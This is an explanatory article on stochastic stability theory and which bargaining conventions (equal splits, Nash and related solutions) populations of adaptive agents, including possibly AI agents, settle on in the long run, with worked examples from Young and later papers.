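# Long-run selection of fairness conventions in populations of adaptive AI agents

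## Bargaining conventions and the long-run prediction

A bargaining convention is a customary way of dividing something between two parties. Landlords and tenants divide a harvest, lawyers and clients divide a settlement, and software agents may have to divide computing time or the gains from a trade. Usually many different divisions could become the convention, because once both sides expect a particular one, neither gains by asking for anything else. Stochastic stability theory, a branch of game theory that economists developed in the early 1990s, is used to predict which division a population will use in the long run. The predicted division is often equal or otherwise fair-looking, even though no agent in the models cares about fairness.

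The theory models people as agents with limited memories who respond to what they have seen and occasionally make mistakes. This description also roughly fits some AI systems. Reinforcement learners adjust their choices through trial and reward. LLM agents use a large language model to make choices based on a prompt that includes their recent interactions. Whether the prediction carries over to populations of such agents is an empirical question.

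Farm leases in Illinois are an example of a convention. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, reviews survey data on several thousand farms, many of them under leases that split the crop between landowner and tenant. Over 98% of these share contracts used one of three splits: half and half, two-fifths to three-fifths, or one-third to two-thirds. Equal shares are customary in the north of the state, while tenants in the south usually take three-fifths or two-thirds. In Tazewell County, in the north, the best farms are almost twice as productive as the worst, yet nearly all of them split the crop equally. Northern land tends to be more productive, so soil quality probably influenced which custom each region adopted. But it does not explain why farms with the same soil use different shares in different regions, or why so few contracts use other shares, such as 55%.

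Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, defines a convention as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing", an idea that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. In bargaining, a convention is a state in which everyone expects the same division and does best by following it, even if the division is unfair or nobody likes it.

### The games

The standard model of this bargaining problem is the Nash demand game, in which two players simultaneously demand shares of a total. If the demands fit within the total, each player gets what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) limit each player to three possible demands from a total of 100. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

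| | Column asks 30 | Column asks 50 | Column asks 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row asks 30** | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | **30, 70** |
| **Row asks 50** | 50, 30 | **50, 50** | 0, 0 |
| **Row asks 70** | **70, 30** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The three cells in bold are the possible conventions: 30–70, 50–50 and 70–30. In each of them the demands add up to exactly 100, so a player who asks for more gets nothing and a player who asks for less receives less. If both players ask for 30, they both get it, but either could have asked for 70 and got it, so that state does not last. The short menu of demands keeps the arithmetic simple. If players could demand any whole number, there would be 99 conventions, one for each split of 100 that gives both players something.

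Unequal conventions require some way to tell the players apart. When landlords meet tenants, everyone can follow the rule "landlords ask for 70". In a single population of indistinguishable agents, an agent cannot tell whether it should ask for 70, so 50–50 is the only convention, as Axtell and colleagues point out.

Two other games recur in this literature. In the contract game, each player proposes a complete division, and the players receive their shares only if the proposals match. A player who asks for less than the other was willing to give therefore gets nothing, whereas in the demand game that player would still get a share.

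In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about its own payoff gains by accepting any positive offer, which gives the proposer an advantage unless proposers have learned to expect refusals.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Long before anyone modelled populations of learners, Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed an answer to the question of how two rational parties should divide a gain. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement. If u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs from a division, and d₁ and d₂ are what the parties get when they fail to agree, it maximises

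(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

When two parties divide 100, value money in the same way and get nothing if they disagree, the Nash product is x(100 − x), where x is the first party's share. It is largest at the equal split, x = 50. When the parties differ, predicting the Nash solution can mean predicting quite unequal shares. If the first party has an outside offer worth 20, the product becomes (x − 20)(100 − x), and the solution gives that party 60. If instead each extra unit matters less to the first party than the one before, so that x units are worth √x to it, the product √x(100 − x) is largest at about 33, and the Nash solution on the three-demand menu is 30–70.

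The product looks arbitrary on its own, so the case for it rests on how it is derived. Four conditions single it out: the parties leave no joint gain unused; parties in identical positions get identical payoffs; changing the units or zero point of one party's payoff does not affect the outcome; and neither does removing options that the parties would not have chosen. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived the solution both from axioms of this kind and from a model of the negotiation as a non-cooperative game. Young later derived it in a third way, by showing that a population of agents who know nothing of the product drifts towards the division that maximises it.

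### Adaptive play

The learning process behind that result is adaptive play, which *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) introduced for coordination games in general. In the two-sided version, a player from one population, say a landlord, meets a player from another, say a tenant, in each period. Each looks at a random sample of what the other population did over the last m periods, treats the frequencies in the sample as a forecast, and chooses the best reply. With a small probability, the player chooses at random instead. In this literature, an error is any choice other than the best reply to what the agent has observed, whether it is a slip or a deliberate experiment.

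These agents are short-sighted in that they do not consider how their current demands will shape what others later expect. In the 2015 review, Young defends this assumption by arguing that one agent in a large population can rarely shift the process within a reasonable time, so there is little to gain from trying. He concedes that this defence weakens in small, close-knit groups, where a respected individual can set a public example. This limitation matters for experiments with AI agents because many of them also use small groups.

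Suppose each agent sees ten past demands by the other side. Under the 50–50 convention all ten are 50, and the best reply is 50. Now suppose some of the ten are errors, with demands of 70 instead. Asking for 30 guarantees 30. Asking for 50 yields, on average, 50 times the share of demands that were not 70, which is 35 after three errors and 30 after four. At four errors, the agent is therefore indifferent between the two and may switch to asking for 30.

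The 30–70 convention is easier to upset. An agent on the favoured side sees ten demands of 30 and asks for 70. If three of the ten are mistaken demands for 50 instead, asking for 70 brings only 49 on average, while asking for 50 brings 50 for certain, so three errors are enough to make the agent switch. Once agents on one side change their demands, the new behaviour appears more often in the other side's samples, and the population can move to a different convention without any further mistakes.

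### Stochastic stability

Without errors, a population that has reached a convention stays there permanently, and the theory cannot rank conventions. Errors eventually break down every convention, which lets the theory rank them by how much time the population spends in each.

Call the equal split A and the 30–70 convention B, and leave 70–30 aside for a moment. Leaving A takes four errors and leaving B takes three. If errors occur independently at rate e, the chance of leaving A in a given period is of the order of e⁴, and the chance of leaving B is of the order of e³. Over a very long run, moves from A to B must balance moves from B to A. Writing s for the share of time in A,

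s × e⁴ = (1 − s) × e³, which gives s = 1/(1 + e).

The population spends about 95% of its time in A at an error rate of 5% and about 99% at 1%, and this share approaches 100% as errors become rarer. Including the 70–30 convention again changes the formula to 1/(1 + 2e), which gives 91% at a 5% error rate and has the same limit. The calculation omits constant factors, such as the number of orders in which the errors can arrive, but these would change only the percentages and not the limit.

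A convention is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as the error rate does. Only A is stochastically stable here. Leaving A takes four errors and returning to it takes three, and that difference of one error is enough to keep the population in A nearly all of the time when errors are rare.

Foster and Young's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990) introduced stochastic stability because existing notions of stability did not cover systems that random shocks keep disturbing. An evolutionarily stable strategy can resist a small group of agents who do something else, and a system returns to an attractor after a small push. In a game between landlords and tenants, 50–50 and 30–70 splits both recover from small pushes, so these notions don't distinguish between them. Kandori, Mailath and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long-Run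 Equilibria in Games* (1993) and Young's 1993 paper then developed the idea into a working method for games.

Young's theorem covers any number of conventions. For each one, the analyst finds the set of transitions leading to it from all the others that requires the fewest errors in total. The convention with the lowest total is the long-run prediction. In the three-demand game with samples of ten, reaching 50–50 from both unequal conventions takes 3 + 3 = 6 errors. Reaching 30–70 takes 7 errors, 3 to get from 70–30 to 50–50 and 4 to get from there to 30–70.

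### Which convention, and when

"The equal split is stochastically stable" is a claim about the limit of rare errors and unlimited time. It does not establish which convention appears first or which one lasts over a period that anyone will observe.

The convention that appears first depends on the starting point and on early luck. Young's review describes an experiment by Gallo in which groups of six human buyers bargained over 17 units with a computerised seller. Eleven of thirteen groups settled on a common demand after 33 rounds on average, but the buyers' share ranged from 9 units in some groups to 14 in others. Young notes that the stochastic models do not directly predict how quickly a norm will form in practice.

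How long a convention lasts depends on how many errors it takes to leave it, which can't be worked out from the long-run shares alone. In the example above, a population that starts in B stays there for about 1/e³ periods. That is 8,000 periods at a 5% error rate and a million at 1%, so a lower error rate makes the prediction sharper but also makes it take longer to come true. Suppose instead that leaving A took fourteen errors and leaving B thirteen. At a 5% error rate, the population would still spend 95% of its time in A, because only the difference between the two counts affects the shares. But a population that started in B would stay there for about 20¹³ periods, or roughly 80 quadrillion.

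Axtell and colleagues simulated their three-demand game with 100 indistinguishable agents, each of which remembered its last ten opponents and chose at random one time in five. One run was close to the equal split after 80 periods. Another, from a different starting state, settled into a pattern where agents demanded 70 or 30 and hardly ever 50. They often clashed or left part of the total unclaimed, and on average each received about a quarter of the total, compared with half under the equal split. This pattern lasted more than a billion periods, although it is not a convention and the equal split is the model's stochastically stable outcome. Axtell and colleagues call this broken ergodicity, a term from physics for a system in which the effect of the starting point would eventually disappear in principle, but realistically not within the system's lifetime.

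The long-run prediction applies to an actual population only if the waiting time, the expected time until errors carry the population from one convention to another, is short compared with the population's life. Software might meet this condition more easily, since programs can play far more rounds than farmers can sign leases, but many experiments with language models stop after a few dozen rounds.

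When a population takes too long to reach the theory's long-run prediction, its outcome over the period of interest depends on its starting point or early chance events (history dependence). Two populations with identical rules can then divide the same resource differently throughout that period, and the long-run prediction is a poor guide to either.

The simplest models give every agent the same rule, memory and error rate, so it is less clear what happens when different kinds of agents mix. The theory does cover differences in information. An agent that sees only a few past demands needs to see only a few aggressive ones before it lowers its own, so a group's long-run share is particularly sensitive to its least informed members. Consistent with this, buyers in Gallo's experiment who all saw eight past demands asked for about 10% more than buyers in groups where most members saw only two.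 In a population that combines several language models, or people and programs, members will differ in more than sample size. They may also respond differently to past demands or make different kinds of error.

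## Young's model of two populations dividing a sum

Young applied adaptive play to the Nash demand game in *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993). His main result is that two populations spend almost all their time in the long run at or very near the Nash bargaining solution if their members take large samples of past demands, choose from finely spaced shares and rarely err. The agents know nothing about the other side's payoffs. Young derived this result by counting how many errors it takes before one side lowers its demand.

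### The process

Landlords and tenants follow adaptive play as described earlier, but now they divide a total of 1 and make demands in multiples of a small step d. Each agent looks at k of the other side's demands, picked at random from a shared record of the last m rounds. If a landlord values a share x at u(x), demanding x is worth u(x) times the fraction of sampled tenant demands that are at most 1 − x. The landlord makes the demand that maximizes this product, and the tenant chooses in the same way. The new pair of demands then enters the record and the oldest pair drops out.

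Young proved that without errors this process eventually reaches a convention, provided that each sample covers no more than half of the record. Incomplete samples matter because they stop the two sides from changing their demands in step. Suppose the record held a single round and everyone saw it. If both players had asked for 70 out of 100, the next pair would both ask for 30, the pair after that would both ask for 70, and so on forever. When agents see only part of a longer record, one side will eventually happen to look at older rounds than the other, and their demands will fit together.

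### When a side gives way

Take a convention in which landlords get x and tenants get 1 − x. Some tenants now err by asking for d more than usual, and a landlord finds that these make up a fraction p of the sample. Sticking to x pays u(x) only when the tenant makes the usual demand, so it is worth (1 − p)u(x). Asking for x − d fits every demand in the sample and is worth u(x − d) for certain. The landlord gives way once

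p ≥ [u(x) − u(x − d)] / u(x), which is about d·u′(x)/u(x) when d is small.

Here u′(x) is the marginal utility at x. The numerator is what the landlord loses by conceding, and the denominator is what the landlord loses if the demands clash. Sawa (2021), in *A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability*, interprets this threshold as the side's resistance to concession.

When the steps are small, other ways out of a convention take more errors. Tenants could err by asking for 2d more, but landlords would then have to make a bigger concession, so it would take more errors before they gave in. Tenants could also err by asking for too little, which might tempt landlords to raise their own demand. But a landlord who asks for x + d gives up a guaranteed x and gets the larger share only from tenants who ask for too little. The higher demand is worthwhile only if nearly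 the whole sample consists of errors.

The tenants have a threshold of the same form, d·v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x), where v is their valuation. Suppose both sides value money linearly and demands are whole units out of 100. At 60–40, landlords lower their demand when 1/60 (1.7%) of their sample departs from the convention, and tenants when 1/40 (2.5%) does. Either side lowering its demand can upset the convention, so the convention's threshold is the lower of the two, 1.7%. At 50–50 both sides have a threshold of 2%, and every other split has a lower threshold.

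In general, the landlords' threshold falls as their share grows, while the tenants' threshold rises. The lower of the two is therefore greatest where they are equal:

u′(x)/u(x) = v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x).

This is also the condition for the Nash product u(x)·v(1 − x) to be at its maximum, since the left side minus the right side is the slope of the product's logarithm. Under Young's criterion, the long-run prediction is the convention that all the others can reach with the fewest errors in total. From any other split, the exit that needs the fewest errors leads one step towards the Nash solution. The total for the Nash solution is therefore the sum of the fewest errors needed to leave each of the other conventions. This sum leaves out only the number needed to leave the Nash solution itself, which is the largest of all, so no other convention can have a lower total.

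Preferences affect the outcome through the same condition. Suppose landlords value money linearly and tenants value a share y at √y, as in the earlier Nash product example. Then u′(x)/u(x) is 1/x and v′(y)/v(y) is 1/(2y), which are equal when x = 2y, so landlords get 2/3 and tenants 1/3. At the equal split, a tenant would give up one unit in 100 after seeing errors in about 1% of the sample, while a landlord would do so only after about 2%. The tenant concedes sooner because one unit matters less to someone with this valuation who already has 50, compared with the risk of getting nothing. Errors therefore shift the split toward landlords more easily than toward tenants until landlords have two-thirds.

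The thresholds also show why the result needs large samples. With whole-unit demands and samples of ten, a single error makes up 10% of what an agent sees, far above the threshold for any split near the middle. Every convention can then break down after one error, and all the splits from 10–90 to 90–10 are stochastically stable. If agents have short memories, the theory can single out one division only with a coarser menu of demands.

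### Three possible demands

The menu of 30, 50 and 70 from the previous section has a coarse step of 20, so the exact formula applies. An agent at the equal split lowers its demand when errors make up (50 − 30)/50, or 40%, of its sample. An agent that gets 70 under an unequal convention does so at (70 − 50)/70, which is 2/7 or about 29%. These fractions, rounded up to whole errors, give the four and three errors counted earlier for samples of ten.

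*Memory retrieval in the demand game with a few possible splits* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario, 2024) gives formulas for every route between the three conventions. With linear payoffs, the formulas produce the following thresholds.

| Move | Error that starts it | Share of the other side's sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 to 30–70 | Second side asks for 70 instead of 50 | 40% |
| 50–50 to 30–70 | First side asks for 30 instead of 50 | 71% |
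| 30–70 to 50–50 | First side asks for 50 instead of 30 | 29% |
| 30–70 to 50–50 | Second side asks for 50 instead of 70 | 60% |
| 30–70 to 70–30 | Second side asks for 30 instead of 70 | 43% |
| 30–70 to 70–30 | First side asks for 70 instead of 30 | 57% |

The transitions out of 50–50 and 30–70 that need the fewest errors both begin with someone asking for too much, as on a fine grid. This changes when the unequal splits are harsher. Suppose the menu is 10, 50 and 90, and the disadvantaged side sees ten demands, two of them mistaken demands for 10 and the other eight for 90. Asking for 10 brings 10, while asking for 90 brings 18 on average. Two generous errors are therefore enough to make the disadvantaged side try for 90, whereas leaving the equal split on this menu takes six errors. Extreme inequality is fragile in this model, but only because the agents who suffer from it have little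 to lose and respond readily to a chance of something better.

### Information as bargaining power

Each threshold is a fraction of a sample, so the number of errors needed to reach it grows with the sample. If landlords sample k₁ demands and tenants k₂, moving either side takes the same number of errors when k₁·u′(x)/u(x) = k₂·v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x). The long-run division then maximises u(x)^k₁ · v(1 − x)^k₂, which is a weighted Nash solution with the sample sizes as weights. With linear payoffs, the shares are proportional to the sample sizes, so landlords who sample twice as many past demands as tenants do get two-thirds.

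Some evidence of this effect exists outside the models. *Bargaining and social structure* (Gallo, 2011) analyses prices at the Fulton wholesale fish market in New York, where Asian buyers paid white sellers significantly less than white buyers did for the same product. The difference appeared only after a few hours of trading, and prices became more uniform over time within the Asian group but not within the white group. Gallo attributes this to news of recent deals spreading faster among the Asian buyers. That fits the timing, but the evidence that these buyers were more closely connected comes from sociological studies of immigrant communities, not from measurements of who talked to whom at the market. The data also cover changes within a day, so they support the idea that information helps a bargainer more than they support a theorem about the very long run.

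On a coarse menu, the effect of better information depends on how unequal the unequal splits are. Bilancini and colleagues varied this inequality and gave the two populations samples of different sizes. On the earlier 30–50–70 menu, with samples of ten on one side and twenty on the other, four errors are enough to move the population from the equal split to 70–30 in favour of the better-informed side. Leaving that convention takes at least five, so the better-informed side gets 70 in the long run. But if the menu is 20, 50 and 80, the equal split is stochastically stable however large the difference in sample size. With linear payoffs, Bilancini and colleagues' formulas imply that an unequal convention can prevail only if it leaves the weaker side at least about 29.3 units out of 100.

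So an apparently fairer menu can produce a less fair outcome, which the weighted Nash solution does not capture. With samples of 15 and 100, that solution gives the two sides about 13% and 87%. But even if the three-split menu includes exactly that division, the long-run prediction is the equal split. Bilancini and colleagues also started from a fine grid and removed the splits closest to the middle, a few at a time, while allowing only errors that reached a neighbouring split. The long-run division at first became more unequal, always in favour of the side with the larger samples, and then jumped to 50–50. Predicting what a population of agents will do therefore requires knowing which demands they can make, as well as what they remember.

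### Mixed populations and changing roles

Young also lets members of the same population differ. The population's resistance is then that of its least resistant members. If landlords have the same preferences but different sample sizes, the smallest sample size becomes their weight in the Nash product. Gallo finds the same when agents get their information through a social network. The least connected members set the weight for the whole group, so a group with a given number of links does best by spreading them evenly among its members.

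A single agent with a small sample can change the predicted division. Suppose tenants sample 100 past demands, 99 landlords sample 200, and one landlord samples only 50. Including that last landlord reduces the landlords' predicted long-run share from two-thirds to one-third. Once he lowers his demand, he may happen to be picked repeatedly until his lower demands fill the tenants' samples, and the tenants then raise their own. These steps require no further errors, so the theory treats them as adding no difficulty to the shift.

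Tenants with samples of 100 ask for more only after seeing almost nothing but concessions, so chance would have to pick the same landlord, one of a hundred, about a hundred times in quick succession. The probability of this does not depend on the error rate, so it drops out of the calculation only when errors become extremely rare. At ordinary error rates, a few extra errors by everyone else would be far more likely to change the convention. The theorem is therefore more informative about populations with a sizeable group of poorly informed members than about populations with one exception. The same caution applies to populations that mix different AI models.

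Young shows that when the same agents are sometimes landlords and sometimes tenants, the long-run division is fifty-fifty even if the agents differ in their preferences and sample sizes. The roles are still visible, so "landlords get 70" can still be a convention, but each role now contains the same mix of agents. The type that gives way first among landlords is also present among tenants, so the two sides have the same resistance when they have the same share. Since a side's resistance falls as its share grows, the two resistances can be equal only when each side gets half.

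Suppose that half of the agents value money linearly and the other half value an amount y at √y. If the first group are always landlords and the second always tenants, the landlords get two-thirds. If everyone takes turns, the agents with square-root valuations are the first to give way in both roles, so the balance condition becomes 1/(2x) = 1/(2(1 − x)), which gives an equal split, x = 1/2. This result doesn't require agents to remember or care what it was like to be a tenant. Unequal conventions can still exist in this model, unlike in the previous section's single population of indistinguishable agents.

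Gallo describes a related case in which buyers and sellers keep their roles but belong to one communication network. If every agent has the same number of equally strong links and the same preferences, the division is again fifty-fifty. Sharing a network makes the two sides equally well informed but doesn't equalize their preferences, so Gallo's model has to assume that preferences are the same, whereas role changes equalize both.

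### Other ways of learning

Young's agents respond to random samples of the past. Binmore, Samuelson and Young's *Equilibrium Selection in Bargaining Models* (2003) examines two other kinds of best-reply learning. In random best-response dynamics, chance determines which agents revise their choices at any moment. In continuous best-response dynamics, the population shifts smoothly towards the best reply. For each kind, the paper gives a different simple condition that is sufficient to identify a stochastically stable outcome. Sáez-Martí and Weibull's *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (1999) instead introduces agents who work out how the other side will respond to the record and choose the best reply to that response.

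Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, take these two papers as evidence that the Nash result is "quite robust" to small changes in the model. That seems fair for best-reply learning in the demand game, but it does not extend to every bargaining game. In the contract game, equally likely errors generally favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the efficient division that gives each side the same fraction of its best possible payoff. The robustness claim also does not cover logit or intentional errors, which the next section discusses.

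Dawid and Dermietzel's own simulations depart further from Young. Their 100 agents belonged to a single population and imitated others who had done well, instead of working out a best reply. When each agent could only commit to a fixed demand, almost everyone soon asked for half. The researchers then added a responsive strategy, in which an agent recognises a fixed demand and asks for the rest. Over runs of 50,000 periods, with a 1% chance of a random change at each update, the population now went through repeated episodes of disagreement and unequal demands.

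A responsive agent and an agent that always asks for half do equally well against each other, so responsive agents can become common by chance. Once they make up more than half of the population, an agent that demands the whole total earns more than half of it on average, because responsive agents let it have everything. Others copy this greedy strategy until its users start meeting one another and getting nothing. The equal split is therefore less secure among imitators that can recognise each other's strategies, even though it is the only stable outcome of the corresponding model without persistent random changes.

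### Persistent and loss-averse bargainers

In the demand game, nobody gets what the two players leave unclaimed. *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (Agastya, 1994) changes this rule so that each side also collects a fixed fraction of any remainder, *a* for landlords and *b* for tenants. A higher fraction represents a more persistent bargainer, and it is an advantage in any single encounter that leaves money unclaimed.

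In the long run, a side that is more persistent in recovering the unclaimed remainder gets a smaller share. If landlords recover a fraction a of any remainder, a landlord who lowers a demand by d and then meets a tenant making the usual demand loses only (1 − a)d. The smaller this loss, the fewer errors it takes to make landlords lower their demands. If tenants recover a fraction b and the two sides have samples of equal size, the long-run division is close to a weighted Nash solution with weights 1 − a for landlords and 1 − b for tenants. With linear payoffs, landlords who recover half of any remainder end up with one-third of the total when tenants recover none. If landlords recovered all of it, they would lose nothing by demanding less, and a single error in their sample could lead them to do so.

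Sawa looks at bargainers who judge outcomes as gains or losses, as prospect theory assumes. Each player first decides whether to take an outside option or to enter the demand game. Entering means giving the option up, and its value becomes the player's reference point. If the demands clash, a player with an option worth r gets nothing and experiences this as a loss of r. The threshold for giving way becomes

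d·u′(x) / [u(x) − u(0)],

where u now measures gains and losses relative to r, so u(0) is negative. The fear of losing r makes the denominator larger and the player quicker to concede. There is also an effect in the other direction. In prospect theory, small changes matter most near the reference point, so a player whose share is only a little above r finds each further concession painful and resists it.

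Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the option. In one of Sawa's examples, the total is 1 and only the first player has an outside option. An option worth 0.1 gives that player about 0.42 in the long run, one worth 0.295 gives about half, and one worth 0.5 gives about 0.6. Tversky and Kahneman estimated from experiments that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. With their parameters, almost any option worth less than half of the total leaves its owner with less than half. This differs from the earlier example, in which an outside offer worth 20 raised a party's share to 60, because that party could still take the offer if bargaining failed, whereas Sawa's players have already given up their options.

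Whether loss aversion weakens a bargainer also depends on where the reference point comes from. Khan (2018), in *Expected Utility Preferences versus Prospect Theory Preferences in Bargaining*, derives it from the demands the agent has just sampled, so it changes with experience. In that model, loss aversion has no effect on the long-run division. Judging outcomes against a reference point increases an agent's share, while giving too much weight to small probabilities reduces it, because a few aggressive demands in the sample then seem more threatening than they are. Sawa's model omits this distortion of probabilities. In both models the long-run division follows from how readily each side gives way, but only in Sawa's does loss aversion make a side give way sooner.

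## How the kind of error changes the division selected

Young's result for the demand game assumes uniform errors, meaning an agent who errs is equally likely to make any demand, however much payoff it loses by doing so. Actual mistakes may follow a pattern. A tenant who tries something new will probably ask for more, not less, and someone with a lot to lose will probably experiment less often. Such patterns make little difference to the long-run division in the Nash demand game, but they can change it considerably in the contract game, where players receive their shares only if they propose the same division.

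When agents make intentional errors, they ask for more than their best reply, never less. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, added such errors to the standard model because they found it implausible that people in an economic conflict would experiment with terms that leave them worse off. Their example is an employer locking out workers whose demands it considers excessive.

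Logit errors become exponentially rarer the more payoff they lose. An agent chooses an option with expected payoff π with probability proportional to exp(π/η), where η measures how noisy its choices are. An error that loses a payoff of L is exp(−L/η) times as likely as the best reply. If η is 0.1, an agent makes an error that loses 0.5 about once for every 150 best replies, and one that loses 1 about once for every 22,000. The exploration rules of learning algorithms differ in much the same way.

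### Four error rules in the contract game

Errors can be uniform or logit, and either kind can be intentional or go in any direction. Hwang, Lim and colleagues (2018) worked out the long-run division for all four combinations in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*. Their model has two populations of equal size, whose members meet in random pairs and usually make the best reply to the current proposals of the entire other population. The thresholds are therefore shares of a population, whereas in Young's model they are shares of a sample.

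Suppose sides A and B divide a resource of size 1. A values a share t at t, and B values the remainder at 2√(1 − t). Their maximum payoffs are 1 for A and 2 for B. An equal split would give them payoffs of 0.5 and 1.41.

| Errors | Long-run division | What defines it | A's share of the resource | Payoffs of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Each side gets the same fraction of its best possible payoff | 0.618 | 0.618 and 1.236 |
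| Uniform, intentional | Nash bargaining solution | The product of the payoffs is as large as possible | 0.667 | 0.667 and 1.155 |
| Logit | Logit solution | An adjusted Nash product is as large as possible | 0.75 | 0.75 and 1 |
| Logit, intentional | Egalitarian solution | Both sides get the same payoff | 0.828 | 0.828 and 0.828 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky condition is t/1 = 2√(1 − t)/2, which gives t² = 1 − t and hence 0.618. The egalitarian condition is t = 2√(1 − t). Writing f for B's payoff, the logit solution maximises the smaller of

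t·f/(f + 2) and f·t/(t + 1),

where 2 and 1 are the best possible payoffs of B and A. Both expressions are the Nash product t·f divided by a term that depends on one side's payoff and its best possible payoff.

Young had derived the result for uniform errors in *Conventional Contracts* (1998), and Naidu and colleagues had derived the result for uniform intentional errors. Economists had long known three of the four solutions from lists of properties that a reasonable division should have. The fourth, the logit solution, was new and comes only from the agents' behaviour.

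None of the four rules splits the resource equally in this example. The egalitarian solution is the furthest from an equal split, giving B only 17% of the resource, because B gets a lot of value from a small share. An outcome can therefore look fair or unfair depending on whether an observer compares shares or payoffs.

### How many errors, and how costly

To see where these results come from, suppose everyone names the contract that gives A a payoff of t and B a payoff of f. Some A-agents then mistakenly name another contract, which would give B a payoff of g. If they make up a fraction p of their population, a B-agent gets (1 − p)f on average by sticking to the usual contract and pg by switching. It switches once

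p ≥ f/(f + g).

The more attractive the other contract is to B-agents, the fewer A-agents must err before B-agents switch to it. If errors can go in any direction, the most effective error is to name the contract B-agents like best. If errors are intentional, A-agents only name contracts that are worse for B-agents, and the most effective error is to ask for slightly more than usual. B-agents then lose little by switching, but about half of the A-agents must err before switching is worthwhile.

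The next table applies this to the contract that gives A 0.618. The last column is the fraction of agents who must err multiplied by the payoff each loses. With logit errors, the probability of a series of errors depends on the sum of these losses. In the contract game, an erring agent loses its whole payoff because the proposals no longer match.

| Error | Fraction of the erring side needed | Payoff each loses | Cost |
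|---|---|---|---|
| A names B's favourite contract | 38% | 0.618 | 0.236 |
| B names A's favourite contract | 38% | 1.236 | 0.472 |
| A asks for slightly more | about 50% | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| B asks for slightly more | about 50% | 1.236 | 0.618 |

With uniform errors, only the number of errors matters. At the 0.618 division, generous errors upset the convention once 38% of either side makes them. At any other division, a smaller fraction of one side is enough, so the 0.618 convention is the hardest to leave. At an equal split of the resource, for example, A-agents switch after errors by only 33% of B-agents.

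With logit errors, A-agents can upset the same contract more easily than B-agents can, because they have less to lose. A larger share for A increases the loss from each A-agent's error but reduces the number of errors needed, since B then gives up less by switching. The total loss is highest, at 0.25, when A gets 0.75, where one-third of the A-agents must err and each loses 0.75.

If errors are both logit and intentional, about half of a population has to err before the population leaves any contract. Because that number barely differs between contracts, the outcome depends on how much payoff each agent loses by erring. The poorer side has less to lose and makes most of the errors, so the hardest contract to leave is the one that gives the poorer side as much as possible, which is the egalitarian solution. This holds even though no agent cares about equality, and even if the two sides value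 the resource differently.

With uniform intentional errors, about half of a population must again err to change the contract. These errors are all equally likely, so the result depends on how far each threshold is above one half. If contracts are 0.01 apart, B-agents at the 0.618 contract give way once 50.33% of A-agents err, while A-agents give way once 50.41% of B-agents err. A's share therefore tends to rise until the two thresholds are equal, at the Nash solution.

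Such small differences matter only in very large populations. With 100 agents on each side, both thresholds round up to 51 errors, and all the contracts that give A between 0.25 and 0.87 are tied as long-run predictions. Hwang and colleagues' theorem avoids these ties by assuming populations large enough for the chosen spacing. For small groups of agents, the theory with uniform intentional errors predicts almost nothing about which moderate division will last.

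### Who brings about a change

Naidu and colleagues illustrate the effect of intentional errors with three contracts, which pay the two sides 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. The middle contract is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it gives each side a third of its maximum. The first is the Nash solution because 5 × 60 is larger than 12 × 20 or 36 × 1.

With uniform errors, 25% of one side must err for the population to leave the middle contract, but only 12% must err for it to leave the first one. With intentional errors, the fractions are 71% and 75%, so the first contract becomes the harder one to leave.

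The two rules also differ in who causes the change. Uniform errors usually upset a contract when members of one side propose terms that are bad for themselves and the other side adopts them. With intentional errors, the people who stand to gain from a change start it. Naidu and colleagues argue that this better describes how customary crop shares change or how employers come to recognise unions. That is plausible, although their paper supports it with a model, not historical data.

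Intentional errors have also been found to favour the smaller population. A change starts when a certain fraction of a population deviates, and a small group is more likely to reach that fraction by chance. In the demand game with linear payoffs, a side with half as many members as the other gets two-thirds in the long run. Group size has no such effect in Young's model, where agents respond to a sample of fixed size.

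### Units and temptations

Multiplying all of one side's payoffs by a constant changes how often that side makes logit errors, because these depend on the payoff at stake. It does not change the side's best replies or how often it makes uniform errors. Suppose B's payoff in the example were √(1 − t) instead of 2√(1 − t). The Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions would still give A 0.618 and 0.667, but the logit and egalitarian solutions would both give A 0.618, down from 0.75 and 0.828. If software agents make logit errors, the scale of the rewards their designer sets could therefore affect how they end up dividing a resource.

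The logit solution is also odd in that a side's long-run payoff can fall when it values the resource more. If both sides value a resource linearly and could each get at most 1, each gets 0.5. If A's valuation of every share then rises by 10%, so that it could get at most 1.1, its long-run payoff falls to about 0.47. The other three solutions would all raise it. Hwang and colleagues trace the fall to the way agents respond to temptation. A's best possible payoff is now higher, so it takes fewer generous errors by B to lure A-agents away from contracts under which they do well. Those contracts become less stable, and the long-run division moves in B's favour.

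### Why the demand game is less sensitive

Generous errors upset a convention much less easily in the demand game than in the contract game, because an agent still gets its usual payoff when the other side asks for too little.

*Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) worked out the effect of logit errors in this game. In the running example, uniform errors, uniform intentional errors and logit errors all lead to the Nash solution, which gives A 0.667. Only logit intentional errors lead to a different division, which gives A about 0.736.

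The following table uses their formulas to show what is required to leave the Nash solution when neighbouring divisions differ by a small step d in A's share.

| Error | Change in A's share | Fraction of the erring side needed | Payoff each loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A asks for one step more | Up | 1.5d | 0.667 | 1.00d |
| B asks for one step more | Down | 1.5d | 1.155 | 1.73d |
| A asks for one step less | Down | nearly all | d | 1.00d |
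| B asks for one step less | Up | nearly all | 1.73d | 1.73d |

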